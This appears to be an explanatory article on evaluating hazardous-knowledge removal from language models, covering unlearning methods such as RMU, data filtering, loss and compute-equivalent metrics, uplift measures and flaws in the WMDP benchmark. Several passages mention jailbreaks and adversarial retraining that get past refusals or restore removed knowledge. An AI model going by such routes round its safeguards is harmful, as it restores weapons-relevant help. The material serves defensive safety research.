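# Measuring whether removing hazardous knowledge from AI models reduces the help they give users

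## What knowledge removal is meant to change for users

Knowledge removal is a family of methods for keeping chosen information out of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers study it mainly for hazardous knowledge, information that could materially help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model so that its outputs no longer show the chosen knowledge. Data filtering leaves documents on the subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both methods are meant to reduce how much the model adds to a user's ability to cause harm. Researchers seldom measure that ability. They usually measure how well the model predicts hazardous text or how many questions on hazardous topics it answers correctly, but neither result is enough to determine what a person could do with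 the model.

### Knowledge in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that turn its input into its output. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, has about 117 billion weights in a file of some 61 gibibytes. During training, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model will complete a sentence about mitochondria correctly, although nobody can point to where in the file that fact is stored. A model "knows" something if its weights make the right answer likely without a document to read from.

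The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The WMDP Benchmark* that people can get past refusal training with adversarial prompts, known as jailbreaks. Removal is meant to leave no hazardous knowledge for a jailbreak to extract. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of a filtering experiment by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, gives the example of a would-be bomb-maker, who gets little help from a model that never learned how bombs are made, even if it doesn't refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that interventions on finished models in general, not just refusal training, leave the unwanted capability in the underlying model. That objection also applies to unlearning if it only hides what the model learned.

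Developers mostly remove knowledge that could help someone work out how to make a weapon, rather than the instructions themselves. Li and colleagues sort biology knowledge into three tiers: general facts that a model should keep, expert-level virology, and instructions for a bioweapon. They remove the expert-level virology, expecting the instructions to become harder to reach without it. This helps keep the instructions secret, because nobody has to write them down in order to remove them, but it also removes knowledge that has legitimate users.

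### Unlearning

An unlearning method needs a forget set of text whose content the model should lose and a retain set of text whose content it should keep.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each next token. For a text of $T$ tokens and weights $\theta$,

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\log P(x_1;\theta) + \log P(x_2 \mid x_1;\theta) + \dots + \log P(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1};\theta)}{T}.$$

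Each training step moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $L$. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{forget}}(\theta).$$

The model gets steadily worse at predicting hazardous text. The loss has no ceiling, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and the weights that predict virology papers also help to predict ordinary English. Developers therefore tend to add a term that protects the retain set, but the damage can still spread. Li and colleagues tried LLMU, a method of this type, on Zephyr-7B, a small open model. The model kept most of its biosecurity knowledge, with accuracy on their biosecurity questions falling only from 63.7% to 59.5%, where guessing gives 25%. But it lost its ability to chat, as its conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad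 test of academic knowledge, fell from 58.1% to 44.7%.

Li and colleagues' own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next. It minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

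$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation at one chosen layer $\ell$ for token $t$ in the model being modified, and $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$ is the same activation in an untouched copy. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ has length one and random entries, drawn once and then fixed. The number $c$ sets how far along $\mathbf{u}$ the target lies. Dividing by $L_f$ and $L_r$, the token counts of the two texts, keeps long documents from dominating, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over documents in each set.

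The forget term pulls the activation of every hazardous token towards a single large, meaningless vector. Later layers then receive much the same noise whatever the hazardous text was about, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that such large activations are hard for those layers to process. The retain term penalises any drift from the original activations on harmless text. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. If it is zero, nothing protects the model's behaviour on harmless text, and if it is very high, the weights hardly change. The method updates only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, which saves memory on large models. To remove knowledge of two subjects, such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, it alternates updates between them.

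On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 31.2% and lowered the MMLU score by one point. The choice of texts explains which other knowledge it damaged. The biology forget set consisted of research papers that question-writers had used for the benchmark. For the retain set, Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text, because they found that text close to the forbidden subject risked teaching the knowledge back. But such general text contains little that distinguishes ordinary virology from hazardous virology. Scores on MMLU's virology and computer security sections dropped sharply, while those on college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues did not unlearn chemistry, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. They also concede that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

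### Data filtering

Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data before training. A classifier, usually a small language model, scores how hazardous each document is. The developer drops documents that score above a threshold and trains a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more hazardous text but also more useful science. The developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the finished model, and changing it later means training again from scratch.

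Filtering is appealing because the model never trains on the removed documents, so an attacker should have less to uncover. This isn't guaranteed, because the classifier misses some documents and a capable model may infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects. Users can also supply the missing information themselves. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) resisted further training on the removed subject but could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

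Several developers have reported filtering training data, in very different degrees of detail. OpenAI has made the most specific statement, about a model with public weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered the training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters from its earlier GPT-4o. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers added that they had roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

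OpenAI's descriptions of training data for its flagship models are vaguer. The data section of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published two days after the gpt-oss card, describes safety classifiers for harmful or sensitive content but doesn't mention a CBRN filter. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes text "filtered for quality and safety" without mentioning weapons. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only a general pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. Wording this general leaves unclear whether OpenAI used a CBRN filter.

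In an experiment published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with and without CBRN documents. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% guessing rate as knowledge, and that fell by 2.9 points from 8.7. Scores on general tests did not drop significantly. They do not state that Anthropic trained any released Claude model this way. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta listed "filtering the data the model learns from" among the protections for its Muse Spark model, but did not name the subjects or methods.

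Outsiders have little information to check these statements against. EleutherAI observed in 2025 that none of the providers who report safety filtering describe how they do it. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI attributed this lack of detail to competition and copyright concerns, and said that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

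### The chain from weights to harm

After a developer has removed the knowledge and the test scores have fallen, four things still separate the model's weights from any harm. A measurement usually covers only one or two of them.

| Link | What it requires | Measurements that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows | The weights make correct information likely | Loss on hazardous text; closed-book questions, with no document supplied; relearning tests, which retrain the model to see how fast the knowledge returns |
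| The user gets a usable answer | The model combines facts into advice that fits the request and does not refuse | Expert grading of written answers; red-teaming, in which testers try to extract harmful output |
| The user acts on it | The person understands the advice, trusts it and follows it | Records of what participants in a human trial do |
| The task succeeds | Skill, materials and time suffice | Success rates in a human trial |

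Evidence for one link supports the next only with a further argument. Li and colleagues provide part of that argument. They argue that a model with a low score on their questions probably lacks the knowledge to help, but that one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to assemble facts into the steps a weapon requires. The inference from a low score holds only while the model relies on its own memory. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search and open web pages, and a model with that tool can fetch a document that a filter had kept out of its training data.

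Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes a test that comes much closer to measuring real help than a multiple-choice test does. Meta's testers disabled most refusals in a version of the model and gave it tasks that would hold up an attacker without help. Another language model graded the written answers against rubrics that experts had checked. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" at half the available points and "likely enabling" at 70%. The model's answers were at least "possibly enabling" on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. However, nobody tried to follow the answers, and Meta notes that experts disagreed over which scores would lead to success in the real world.

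In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could put it to work. They add that testers rarely check how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

### Uplift and the removal effect

That comparison with a search engine defines uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their questions on the "build" stage of a biological weapon mostly cover knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find online. Removing such knowledge from a model's weights lowers its closed-book score but may delay a user with a browser by only a few minutes.

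Let $Y$ be the average result of a group of people on some task, for instance the percentage who complete it. Uplift as a difference is

$$D = Y(\text{model plus internet}) - Y(\text{internet}).$$

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it:

$$U = \frac{Y(\text{model plus internet})}{Y(\text{internet})}.$$

A $U$ of 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody does with it, $U$ is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has made a new capability available. The ratio has no units, so in principle it can be used to compare tasks that are scored differently. But it depends heavily on how hard the task is. If the success rate rises from 1% to 5%, $U = 5$ and $D = 4$ percentage points. If 55% of people succeed with the internet alone, $U$ cannot exceed about 1.8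 even if every user of the model succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues offer $U \geq 5$ as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concern, and a task that easy could never reach it. Studies should therefore report both group averages so that readers can compute either measure.

Removal calls for one more group. Call the model without removal the intact model, and the same model after unlearning, or trained on filtered data, the reduced model. With internet access for everyone, the removal effect is

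$$R = Y(\text{intact}) - Y(\text{reduced}),$$

and the share of uplift removed is $R/D$, where $D$ is the uplift from the intact model. No published human trial appears to have included a group using an unlearned or filtered model, so an example has to be partly invented. Suppose that 55.3% of people succeed with the internet only, 68.8% with the intact model and 60% with the reduced one. The first two figures come from a real trial, which the section on human trials describes; the 60% is made up. Then

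$$D = 68.8 - 55.3 = 13.5 \text{ points}, \qquad R = 68.8 - 60 = 8.8 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{R}{D} = \frac{8.8}{13.5} \approx 65\%.$$

The reduced model still gives its users 4.7 points more than the internet does. Measured as a ratio, uplift falls from 1.24 to 1.08, and the part above 1 shrinks by the same 65%.

The share $R/D$ is unreliable when $D$ is close to zero, because there is hardly any uplift to remove and small errors in the group averages can give the share almost any value. It can exceed 100% if the reduced model misleads people into doing worse than they would have done with a search engine. A large $R$ on a hazardous task doesn't show that the removal was precise, because a model that could no longer hold a conversation, like Zephyr-7B after LLMU, would also produce one. Calculating $R$ for legitimate work shows how much useful help was lost. It should be near zero for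 a student revising virology, but RMU's losses on virology questions give reason to doubt that it would be.

### Served models and public weights

What removal has to withstand depends on who holds the model's weights. When a company serves a model over the internet, users can send it text and, if the company offers the option, have it trained further on their own data. Removal then has to survive jailbreaks. Further training is easier to handle, because the company can run unlearning after the customer's training and before deploying the model, as Li and colleagues propose. They also suggest keeping two versions, a reduced model for the public and the intact one for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. Many people with a legitimate need for the removed knowledge would then still have access to it. The company can also watch for misuse and close accounts.

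None of this is available once the weights are public. OpenAI acknowledged in its gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals, and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. For such models, removal has to withstand any further training attackers can afford. RMU's designers place retraining after unlearning outside the threat they address. OpenAI adversarially retrained gpt-oss-120b before release and concluded that the retrained model stayed below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability.

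So $Y(\text{reduced})$ for a given model depends on how users can access it and what they do to it first. For a served model, the relevant users are people with a good jailbreak. For public weights, they include people who have first tried to train the knowledge back in. If retraining fully restored the knowledge, the 8.8 points in the example would apply only to users who had not retrained the model.

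## Loss on hazardous text as a measure of removal

Measuring loss on hazardous text is the easiest way to check whether removal has worked. A developer runs the text through the intact and the reduced model and compares how well each predicts it, without writing questions, hiring graders or recruiting participants. The comparison covers only what the model knows, which is the first step from weights to harm. It can mislead even about that knowledge, because loss is an average over every token in a text and only a few of those tokens may carry hazardous facts.

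### From loss to probability

The full name of this measure is cross-entropy loss. Since it is the average negative log-probability per token, a loss of $L$ on a text $x$ of $T$ tokens means that the model gives the whole text a probability of

$$p(x) = e^{-TL}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity on another scale:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

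The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains perplexity as the average number of real choices a model has for each token. A model that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0. A model that assigns equal probability to all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary has a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of about 11.5.

To judge removal, a developer calculates two differences on text that neither model trained on:

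$$\Delta_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{reduced}}(\text{forget}) - L_{\text{intact}}(\text{forget}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{retain}} = L_{\text{reduced}}(\text{retain}) - L_{\text{intact}}(\text{retain}).$$

The first should be large and the second close to zero. If the loss on a particular $n$-token answer rises by $\Delta$ nats per token, that answer becomes $e^{n\Delta}$ times less probable. For example, a rise of 0.1 nats per token makes a 20-token answer $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times less probable.

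That factor applies to one exact wording, and a model can give the same information in other words. In a test on private information reported in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), unlearning cut the probability of the original answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model replied with a paraphrase that still contained the sensitive content.

### Loss restated as training compute

The same rise in loss can represent very different amounts of learning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a model needs far less data and compute to go from a loss of 10 to 9 than from 3 to 2. Several research teams therefore convert a reduced model's loss into the amount of compute needed to train an ordinary model, on unfiltered data, to the same loss on the same text.

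The conversion starts with a series of ordinary models trained with different amounts of compute $C$. Their losses on the hazardous text usually lie close to a power law, $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$. Solving for $C$ at the reduced model's loss, and dividing by the compute that the intact model used, gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{equivalent}}}{C_{\text{intact}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{reduced}}}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

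Because $\beta$ is small, modest changes in loss correspond to large changes in compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimated it at about 0.054 for general text. At that value, a rise in loss from 3.0 to 3.3 nats gives a compute ratio of $(1/1.1)^{18.5} \approx 0.17$, so the reduced model predicts the text no better than an ordinary model trained with about 17% of the compute.

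In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their classifier labelled single tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, called loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never sees them. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about 7,000 times less compute to reach the same medical loss as a model trained with placeholders. When whole documents were filtered instead, the difference was about 30 times. Both differences grew with model size. Filtering documents is less precise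 because only about half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical, while many of the documents kept contained a few medical tokens.

Shilov and colleagues left the hazardous subject in the training data but confined what the model learned from it to a small set of reserved weights in each layer. In their method, selective gradient masking, text labelled as belonging to the subject updates only those weights. Some of the other text trains the model with the reserved weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The team tested this on a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with a weak filter, which dropped biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental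 science.

They report a compute penalty, the percentage of training that an ordinary model could skip and still match the reduced model's loss.

| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained on general text for more of those steps. By this measure, all three methods removed biology knowledge about equally well, but they differed far more in what else the models lost.

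Loss can also be converted into the amount of data an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Shilov and colleagues used this to measure how much a model learns from text that a classifier has missed. They trained a model of 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they zeroed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

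In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained the largest models in this line of work, with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They put virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules that a developer can switch off. Their compute ratio is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss as the model with the knowledge removed. As models grew, the ratio on removed subjects fell, both for the modules and for ordinary data filtering, while the ratio on retained text stayed high. They suggest that a small model's progress on virology papers is mostly progress in general English, which a filtered model makes too, while larger models learn more that is specific to the subject, so removal takes more away from them.

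With 200 million weights, the modular model still had a ratio of about 0.7 on the removed subjects, compared with Rathi and Radford's 1/7,000. Compute figures can rank methods within a study but not across studies, and these two have different baselines. The four subjects together made up only 1% as much text as the rest of Roland and colleagues' training data, so even their intact model had learned little about them. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical. Roland and colleagues also followed one ordinary model through its training, whereas Rathi and Radford compared finished models of different sizes.

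Removal can visibly change what a model writes even when the ratio is moderate. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues filtered out stories about deadlines, and the ratio on such stories was 0.65. They gave the models the start of a story about a boy with ten minutes left before a fireworks show. The ordinary model wrote that time was running out. The filtered model dropped the deadline and wrote about cooking for a party, in mostly readable English. This is one sample from one prompt, but it shows the kind of loss that removal should produce, where the model loses the filtered subject but can still write English.

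### The case for loss

Loss can reveal changes in models that are too weak for other tests. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that their scores could not show whether filtering had an effect. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for Li and colleagues' hazardous-knowledge questions. Because loss works at this scale, researchers can train dozens of small models and vary one choice at a time, which would be expensive with full-sized models. Rathi and Radford used this approach to find that starting to filter 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective.

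Loss is also continuous, so it can separate models whose multiple-choice scores are nearly the same. Those scores cannot usefully fall below the guessing rate, and both of Rathi and Radford's kinds of filtering brought models close to it on a set of medical entrance questions. Measured by loss, the same two models had very different compute factors, 30 and 7,000. Loss on running text does not depend on answer options, which a model can sometimes eliminate without knowing the subject. Cloze scoring, which compares the probabilities of full answers, keeps part of this advantage.

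Some evidence suggests that loss tracks ability. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) studies accidental forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it trains on a new subject. In one model with 6.9 billion weights, a change to the training reduced forgetting by 73.9% measured as loss and by 83.6% measured on five tasks, so loss slightly understated the benefit. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had the highest medical losses, and another language model judged their answers to consumers' health questions correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

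Other researchers have tested the measures themselves. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) proposes training 30 models with the target knowledge and 30 without it, and checking how reliably a measure distinguishes the two groups. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applied such a test to models that handle images as well as text. The probability of the correct answer, another form of loss on that answer, scored 0.924 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Fill-in-the-blank and classification scores separated the groups less well. However, these models either had or had not trained on the knowledge, and the test is harder when someone has tried to hide knowledge that a model once had.

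The researchers who rely on loss are cautious about it. Roland and colleagues call it a strong predictor of task performance but say it may not give a complete picture. Rathi and Radford describe it as "somewhat 'privileged' by loss masking", since that method acts directly on loss. They added the exam and health questions for this reason. Shilov and colleagues write that their loss results may not reflect performance on real tasks and do not prove that a dangerous capability is gone. They also warn against taking the 95% penalty for simple filtering as proof that such filtering suffices, because frontier models may learn from the few documents a filter misses.

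### Facts that disappear in the average

Suppose that a technical document has 1,000 tokens and that 20 of them carry the hazardous facts, such as names and quantities. The rest are grammar, background and references. The intact model's average loss on the document is 2.5 nats per token. One reduced model has lost the facts, and its loss on each of those 20 tokens is 2 nats higher. Another has lost no facts but predicts the style of scientific papers less well, which raises its loss on every token by 0.1 nats.

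| Invented model | Tokens affected | Rise on each | Rise in average loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts removed | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 75% |
| Style changed | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 48% |

The last column uses the exponent of 0.054 given above. By either measure, removal looks more successful in the model that still has every fact. Converting loss to compute makes it easier to interpret but carries over any error in the average.

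*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies some arbitrarily long string with near certainty, it must copy other strings wrongly while its loss on them approaches zero. The hard string in the experiments was a row of zeros ending in a single one. The model's probability of copying that last digit collapsed as the string grew, but one bad token among $N$ adds only its own loss divided by $N$ to the average loss.

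Ordinary text seems to have a similar imbalance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only 9% of tokens counted as key. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% had a correlation close to zero.

Researchers can reduce the problem by removing unrelated tokens from the test text before measuring loss, as Rathi and Radford did with their medical text. Roland and colleagues added general scientific papers, processed in the same way as the virology papers, to every model's training data so that unfamiliar formatting would not be mistaken for missing knowledge. A developer could also subtract the rise in loss on harmless papers written in the same style from the rise on hazardous text. In the invented example, this would leave 0.04 for the model that lost the facts and zero for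 the one that changed style.

Measuring loss on individual tokens also helps, though researchers have interpreted the results in opposite ways. Shilov and colleagues worried that a few tokens with enormous losses might be raising the average while the model predicted the rest as well as before. They found instead that loss had risen moderately across many biology tokens, which they took as a sign of real removal. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a module raised loss mainly on a sparse set of subject-specific words, and they interpreted this as precise removal. Both patterns are consistent with success. Someone who knows the subject has to mark the tokens that carry the hazardous facts to tell whether those facts are gone.

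### High loss without ignorance

A model that knows no medicine can still predict much of a medical paper, because most of the paper is ordinary English. Removing medical knowledge should therefore raise the loss only to a certain level. Rathi and Radford applied RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, to their own models. The loss on medical text was then 10.73 nats, about three times that of a model trained with placeholders. This is a perplexity of about 46,000 with a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so the unlearned model was close to guessing at random, even on words like "the".

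By loss alone, RMU would be the best removal method in the comparison. But the RMU model can no longer predict even common words in a medical paper, which means that RMU has disrupted its processing of the whole text, and the knowledge may still be in the weights. With further training, the model's loss fell steeply within a couple of steps, much faster than in the filtered models, which is the kind of evidence that relearning tests provide.

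The natural target for an unlearned model's loss on hazardous text is the loss of a model that never saw that text. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) objects that developers do not have such a model, and would not need unlearning if they did. A small model trained on filtered data can give a rough estimate of the target loss, but the target for a large model remains a guess.

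Deleting weights can leave a model giving absurdly low probabilities to certain tokens, which inflates the loss even though a trivial adjustment would fix the problem. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary, using both biology and general text, and measured the loss afterwards. Any remaining rise was not due to a fault that such a correction could fix. The procedure would not undo more complicated disruption inside the model.

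Misplaced confidence can raise the loss as well. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that chooses between two answers, is right a fraction $a$ of the time and always gives its choice the same probability $c$. Its loss is

$$L = -a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c).$$

A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 80% has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 99.9% has a loss of 0.69, because each of its rare errors adds a large loss. If the first were the model before removal and the second the model after, the rise in loss would suggest that knowledge had been removed, even though a user would get more correct answers.

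### What loss leaves out about the user

People can use what is in a text without being able to predict it well. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people had higher perplexity than language models. A virologist would probably predict the tokens of a virology paper less accurately than a language model that could give no useful advice on an experiment. Loss therefore measures something different from the ability to help with a task, even when it accurately reflects what the weights contain.

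Loss on hazardous text also doesn't account for the user's other sources of information. The same rise in loss could reflect a missing fact that any web search would supply or missing advice that a novice could not find anywhere else. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used hazardous text when it was in the prompt, and loss measured without such text in the prompt does not detect this ability.

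Loss can also understate the effect of removal. A rise of 0.04 nats might stop a user completely if the 20 affected tokens held the one step the user could not work out alone. Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues all measured models without giving them to people, so their results cannot show how many nats, or how large a compute factor, would make a user fail. Experiments that measure both loss and uplift are needed to find out whether one predicts the other at all.

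## Question benchmarks and their errors

A test question can show whether a model knows a single fact, which the average loss on running text would hide. Researchers who study removal therefore usually report accuracy on questions as well as loss, and many use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss, but a model can choose the right option without knowing the subject, and it can fail questions about things that its weights still contain.

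### Questions chosen to sit near the hazard

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first described the stages of an attack, then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

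A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so Li and colleagues looked for questions that cover topics close to the hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. Some cover a precursor, such as published research on making viruses more transmissible, which overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to design a new virus. Others cover a single component of a cyberweapon, or chemistry that borders on sensitive topics. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts also checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Outside lawyers helped check the set against US export controls.

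This screening removed 122 biology questions from the public set, and Li and colleagues kept them as a private test. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning with RMU. This is the best evidence that the public questions can serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. However, both sets came from the same writing process and have the same format, so a flaw in the format would affect both.

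The cybersecurity questions often test a skill more than a fact. In 881 of them, the model has to read assembly code, program functions or network packets. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a different unlearning method, searched the forget set that Li and colleagues supply for keywords from the correct answers. It found a keyword for 92.9% of biology questions but only 46.1% of cybersecurity questions, and four of the five cybersecurity matches it examined were coincidences of wording. It estimates that the forget set could teach the answers to only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, though five examples are too few for a precise figure. The mismatch matters for unlearning because a model that can no longer trace a program will fail many of these questions even if it has forgotten nothing about attacks.

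### Correcting for guessing

With four options, a model that knows nothing should still get about 25% of the questions right. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

In the current version of Li and colleagues' paper, RMU lowers the biology accuracy of Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion weights, from 75.3% to 30.7%. Accuracy falls by 59% of its original value, while the estimated knowledge $k$ falls by 89%, from 0.67 to 0.08.

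| Model | Biology accuracy | Biology $k$ | Cybersecurity accuracy | Cybersecurity $k$ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 0.52 → 0.08 | 44.0% → 28.2% | 0.25 → 0.04 | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 0.67 → 0.08 | 49.7% → 29.0% | 0.33 → 0.05 | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 0.66 → 0.12 | 52.0% → 30.8% | 0.36 → 0.08 | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These results made RMU the standard method for later work to beat. Two older methods, SCRUB and SSD, left Zephyr-7B with biology scores of 43.8% and 50.2% and lowered its MMLU score far more than RMU did. RMU also seemed selective, because Yi-34B's accuracy on chemistry, which Li and colleagues did not try to remove, fell only from 58.6% to 55.4%. The cybersecurity result is less impressive than the biology one because the intact models had a $k$ of only 0.25 to 0.36, so their $k$ had less room to fall.

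The correction treats each answer as either known or guessed. A model that could rule out two options on every question and then guess would score 50% and get a $k$ of 0.33 without knowing any answer outright. A model that guesses at random on 1,273 questions will usually score within about 2.4 points of 25%, which corresponds to a $k$ between −0.03 and 0.03. Yi-34B's remaining $k$ of 0.08 is above this range, so it reflects more than luck, but it may not reflect knowledge of biology.

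### Answers that models can guess

A model can score well above 25% using only the wording of the options. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The formula would give this rule a $k$ of 0.28, even though it requires no knowledge of biology.

The researchers then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. The models chose correctly 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% of the time. At least one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, probably hadn't memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP came out. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180, so they were probably using many of the same cues.

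*Deep Ignorance* introduces two repaired versions of the biology test. One drops the 405 questions and keeps the other 868. Subtracting the dropped questions from the earlier results shows that the three models had correctly guessed about 34%, 29% and 27% of the remaining 868 from the options, much closer to chance than on the full test. Some weak questions remain, because this version keeps those that only one or two of the models could guess.

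The other version has 1,076 cloze items, in which the model sees the question without any options. The researchers calculate the model's average loss per token on each of the four answers, given the question, and count the answer with the lowest loss, and therefore the lowest perplexity, as the model's choice. Averaging means that long answers are not penalized just for having more tokens. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers. At least 208 of the 405 guessable questions remain, but the model cannot compare their options because it never sees them together.

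The repairs lower the scores of models with and without removal. *Deep Ignorance*'s unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full biology set, 73.3% on the guessable questions and 43.2% on the other 868, which make up the repaired set. Its $k$ is 0.37 on the full set and 0.24 on the repaired one. The stricter of two data filters removed 46% of the above-chance score on the full set and 47% on the repaired one, so the shortcuts hardly changed the estimate for this filter. The looser filter removed 42% on the full set and 51% on the repaired one.

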